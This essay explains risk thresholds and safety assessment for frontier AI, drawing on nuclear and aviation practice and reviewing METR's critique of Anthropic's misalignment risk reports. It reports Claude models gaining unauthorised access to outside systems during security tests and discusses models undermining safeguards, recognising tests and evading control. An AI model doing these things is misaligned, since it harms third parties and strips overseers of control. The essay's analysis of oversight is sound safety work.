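In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals for power reactors. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a one-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about one in two million a year. Tracing an accident through to individual deaths takes a lot of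 work, so the NRC often uses a simpler benchmark: a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years.

The NRC left sabotage out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and it dealt with saboteurs through separate security rules. A reactor can therefore meet the goals even if it is easy to attack.

American and European aviation regulators apply the limit of about one in a billion per flight hour separately to each failure that could destroy a large airliner. According to European guidance, the limit is based on past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" by their own account, that an airliner has about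 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

The limit therefore depends on a guess about the length of the list. If an airliner had 1,000 such failures, each exactly at its limit, their combined rate would be one in a million hours, ten times the target, even though each failure would pass an individual check.

The limit also applies only to failures that somebody has rated catastrophic. Boeing gave a lower rating to false activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software in normal flight, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct the problem. The software activated falsely before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed a total of 346 people.

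When an assessor compares a total risk with a limit, the total includes only the risks listed in the table. Suppose a reactor's calculated risk of core damage is one in 30,000 a year, below the benchmark of one in 10,000. If unknown and underappreciated causes add four times as much risk, the ratio that NASA's record suggests for new systems, the true risk is one in 6,000 a year, which exceeds the benchmark.

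### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of limit for AI. A *risk threshold* states how much risk is too much. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A *capability threshold* states an ability that requires the developer to respond once a model has it, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because people care about the harm rather than the skill, but much harder to evaluate reliably.

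They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Suppose a developer adopts the limit of 0.1 percentage points. Its analysts estimate that a model that completes 50% of a set of simulated break-ins would add 0.05 points to the risk, and one that completes 80% would add 0.2. The developer sets its capability threshold at 50%, and its testers then only have to count the break-ins a model completes.

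This is practical, but the original estimate still matters. If the analysts' figures were four times too low, a model at the 50% threshold would add 0.2 points, twice the limit. People who see only the threshold may not realise it depends on a rough estimate. Koessler and colleagues would rely more directly on risk estimates if these became more reliable. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues describe one such arrangement, in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a limit set in advance.

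OpenAI's actions in August 2026 show the use and limits of a capability threshold. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the company paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a danger sign OpenAI had chosen beforehand. The following week's issue (X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026) reported a broader slowdown, this time in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had caught officials unawares.

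It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One difficulty is that new models solve nearly all of Anthropic's best task-based tests, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

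### Measures that don't need a complete list

A developer can leave a *safety margin* by acting before a model reaches the level that analysts consider dangerous. In the example, it could lower the threshold from 50% of the break-ins to 30%. The lower threshold leaves room for tests that understate the model's ability and for improvements between tests. But a margin protects only against errors about the capability it covers. A lower threshold for break-ins won't help if the model turns out to be good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords.

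**Staged release** limits the number of people exposed to a fault before anyone discovers it. Suppose a chatbot has a harmful fault that nobody has listed and that appears once in 100,000 conversations. If the developer starts with a small group who hold 300,000 conversations, there is a 95% chance that the fault will appear, and it will harm about three people on average. If everyone gets access at once and the fault goes unnoticed for 100 million conversations, it will harm about 1,000.

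Staged release works much less well for rare disasters. A fault that appears once in 100 million conversations has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in the small trial. Staged release also doesn't help with harm that happens during testing, as at Hugging Face. It doesn't help with a model that anyone can download either, because the developer can't take back the copies.

Monitoring can reveal harms that nobody predicted, provided that it covers the records that show them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which staff discovered in August while assembling material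 for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the original search provided, but it concerns only one kind of incident. The search might have missed a model that caused harm without going online.

Safeguards need monitoring too. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and ai.rud.is says the company had not noticed it earlier. Anthropic changed its past assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. An assessor whose event tree assumed the classifiers were working would have used the wrong probability for most of a year.

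The ability to halt a system is valuable because someone can use it without knowing which scenario is under way. That person must still notice that something is wrong and have the authority to act, which the team in Mylius's example lacked. Halting also can't undo harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately for the company's internal use of AI.

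Some defences work against many scenarios because they limit the harm itself instead of blocking a particular cause. If the invented software company limits its agent's payments to $10,000 a day, the limit applies whether an attacker has tricked the agent, the agent has misread an invoice, or something nobody imagined has happened. But the limit fails if the agent can change it. Nuclear engineers prepare for the failure of a safeguard by using several different layers, such as automatic cooling, a containment building and emergency plans for people nearby. Touzet and colleagues describe this approach, *defence in depth*, as a way to avoid relying on any single safeguard.

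### Guarantees for unacceptable events

Touzet and colleagues want deterministic guarantees for harms so severe that their probability must be zero, and probabilistic assessment for the rest.

Their examples from other industries show how such a guarantee works. Reactor designers must show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a major pipe break, even if the worst possible single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. An aircraft must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off. Both requirements apply however unlikely the event is. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight goes further and doesn't accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. It relies on evidence such as measurements and tests of materials.

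These guarantees don't require a probability, but they still require a list, because somebody has to choose which accidents the design must survive. In 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose owner had planned for one of about 6 metres.

Touzet and colleagues give three reasons why such guarantees are not currently available for AI. General-purpose models can behave in so many ways that nobody can draw up a complete and stable list of accidents to test for. Models can find ways around a safety rule, so even a clearly defined boundary may not hold. Developers also can't directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a system.

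A guarantee about a model's surroundings, such as that it can't reach the internet, seems more realistic than one about its behaviour, but someone has to check the connection itself. In the four incidents that Anthropic described, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

If a regulator today demanded guarantees against every catastrophic outcome, developers of the most capable models couldn't supply them. The regulator would have to forbid those models or accept weaker evidence. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

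### What the rules and company frameworks require

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to both list and estimate systemic risks, meaning the gravest risks of the most advanced models. California's Senate Bill 53 became law later that year and has applied since January 2026. Companies also have their own frameworks, which Jackson and colleagues trace to a 2024 AI summit in Seoul where 16 developers signed safety commitments. The entries below describe the frameworks OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

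| Document | Listing | Estimation | Unforeseen risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Likelihood and severity, in numbers or words | Open-ended tests, safety margins and monitoring after release |
| California's SB 53 | The law names the types of catastrophe | An assessment, but not necessarily a probability | The definition covers only "foreseeable" risks |
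| Anthropic's risk reports | Named routes to harm | Verbal ratings, such as "very unlikely" | Separate claims about unknown misalignment |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Selected categories of capability | Levels of capability, "High" and "Critical" | A second group of categories for further research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capabilities on foreseeable routes to severe harm | Levels of capability | Regular review of the framework |

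The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, using sources such as past incidents and near misses. They write scenarios for each systemic risk, model how it could lead to harm, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate", so a developer can comply without calculating anything.

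The code covers unforeseen risks in more detail than the other four. Signatories must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and allow a safety margin for the limits of their assessments and safeguards. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risk and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Other kinds of disaster fall outside the definition, regardless of their scale.

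The law partly makes up for this by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Internal use can cause harm before the public has access to a model.

OpenAI's framework includes measurability among its criteria for the categories it tracks most closely. This helps because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but it also gives a company a reason to leave out the risks it understands least. The framework still monitors some of those risks in its second group, which included models that undermine their own safeguards, but it doesn't set the same thresholds for them.

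In an earlier risk report, Anthropic named eight routes to catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. These routes included poisoning the training data of future models and manipulating decisions inside governments. Anthropic then added a catch-all entry, "Other pathways", and rated it in words instead of estimating a frequency and a loss.

A company can also assess a risk without committing to act on the result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.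 Flexibility is useful when thresholds come from rough estimates, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know what the company would do after an alarming result.

### METR's review of a low estimate

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of July 15 and concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The company had earlier called this risk "very low", and then, in Anthropic's words for a later assessment, "very low, but higher than" before. The argument has eight main claims, which Anthropic expresses in words. They include the following:

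- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that nobody has detected, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.
- The list of threats is sufficient.

The last claim is that the list covers the important threats. If the list missed one, the conclusion could be wrong even if all the other claims were true. The claim about safeguards is noticeably weaker than the one about undetected misalignment, so the argument depends heavily on the models lacking either dangerous aims or the ability to pursue them.

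In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

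These judgements are consistent. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model's risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm. The assessor then runs tests that give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. A reassuring result raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 91%. If the tests missed a high risk 5% of the time, the same result would raise it to more than 99%.

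| Confidence that the risk is low | Before the tests | After weak tests | After strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| More capable model | 60% | 64% | 97% |

The best guess is "low" in every case. When the tests are weak, though, nearly all of the assessor's confidence comes from prior belief, and that confidence falls sharply once a more capable model removes the reason for the belief. METR gave a similar reason a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the risk from two older Claude models was low, partly because of their limited capabilities, and warned that the evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning.

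Anthropic's own list of limitations includes several of the same weaknesses. Dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole field lacks settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

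The review was also relatively lightweight, according to Jurkovic and colleagues, and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they were judging the company's account of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The greater access let METR form a better-informed opinion, but because of the redactions, readers could check less of the reasoning behind it.

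In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough for this work, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The point about authority is hard to dispute. But METR has published criticism despite these ties. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a risk was high and Anthropic disagreed.

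METR's reasoning is a better argument for continuing to use the July models than for building much stronger ones. A developer relying on this reasoning would need a new assessment whenever capabilities grew substantially, including for unreleased models. METR (2026) therefore favours periodic assessments of a whole company over one-off checks when a model is released.
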